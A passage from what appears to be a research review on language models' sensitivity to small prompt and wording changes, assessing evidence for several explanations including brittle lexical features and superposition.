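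Results are mixed on whether writing out its reasoning makes a model less sensitive to changes in its prompt. With written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 still lost an average of 2.4 points under the most harmful word changes, compared with 2.8 without it. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on 100 arithmetic problems from 42% to 90%, but typos made by swapping letters lowered it to 70%. By contrast, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's causal judgements hardly changed across eight combinations of content and prompt, and that written reasoning made many other models more consistent.

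All these tests resemble adding random noise to an image. They measure how often an ordinary change flips an answer, but they don't search for the smallest change that would.

### Which views have language-model evidence

The first view has the most direct evidence, from the two-number maps and the stable regions, though neither gives a margin. Fort's experiments address only part of the second view, because they link vulnerability to the number of dimensions but not to the error rate.

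The third view has some support in text, where people can see some of the brittle features. Gardner and colleagues mention a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, in which "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the answer is yes. A model can score well by using such words, much as the film-review classifier used ratings. But none of these studies trained a new language model on perturbed, relabelled texts, the experiment that provided the strongest evidence in images.

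Testing the fourth view would require sibling models. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format works on one model is only weakly related to how well it works on another. Model-specific defects could cause this, but so could the models' different designs and training data.

The fifth view remains largely untested on language models, even though superposition is a common idea in research on them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora and colleagues, 2026) examines the link between superposition and adversarial examples mainly through synthetic experiments, and Gorton and Lewis used toy networks and image classifiers. The survey's evidence from language models is about a different prediction, how a model's training loss falls as its layers get wider. The stability of activations is also a difficulty for this view, because if later layers correct small errors,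 weak interference between features may fade before it reaches the output. To test the view, researchers would need to find the most harmful perturbations of a limited length and compare them with measured overlaps between the model's stored features.
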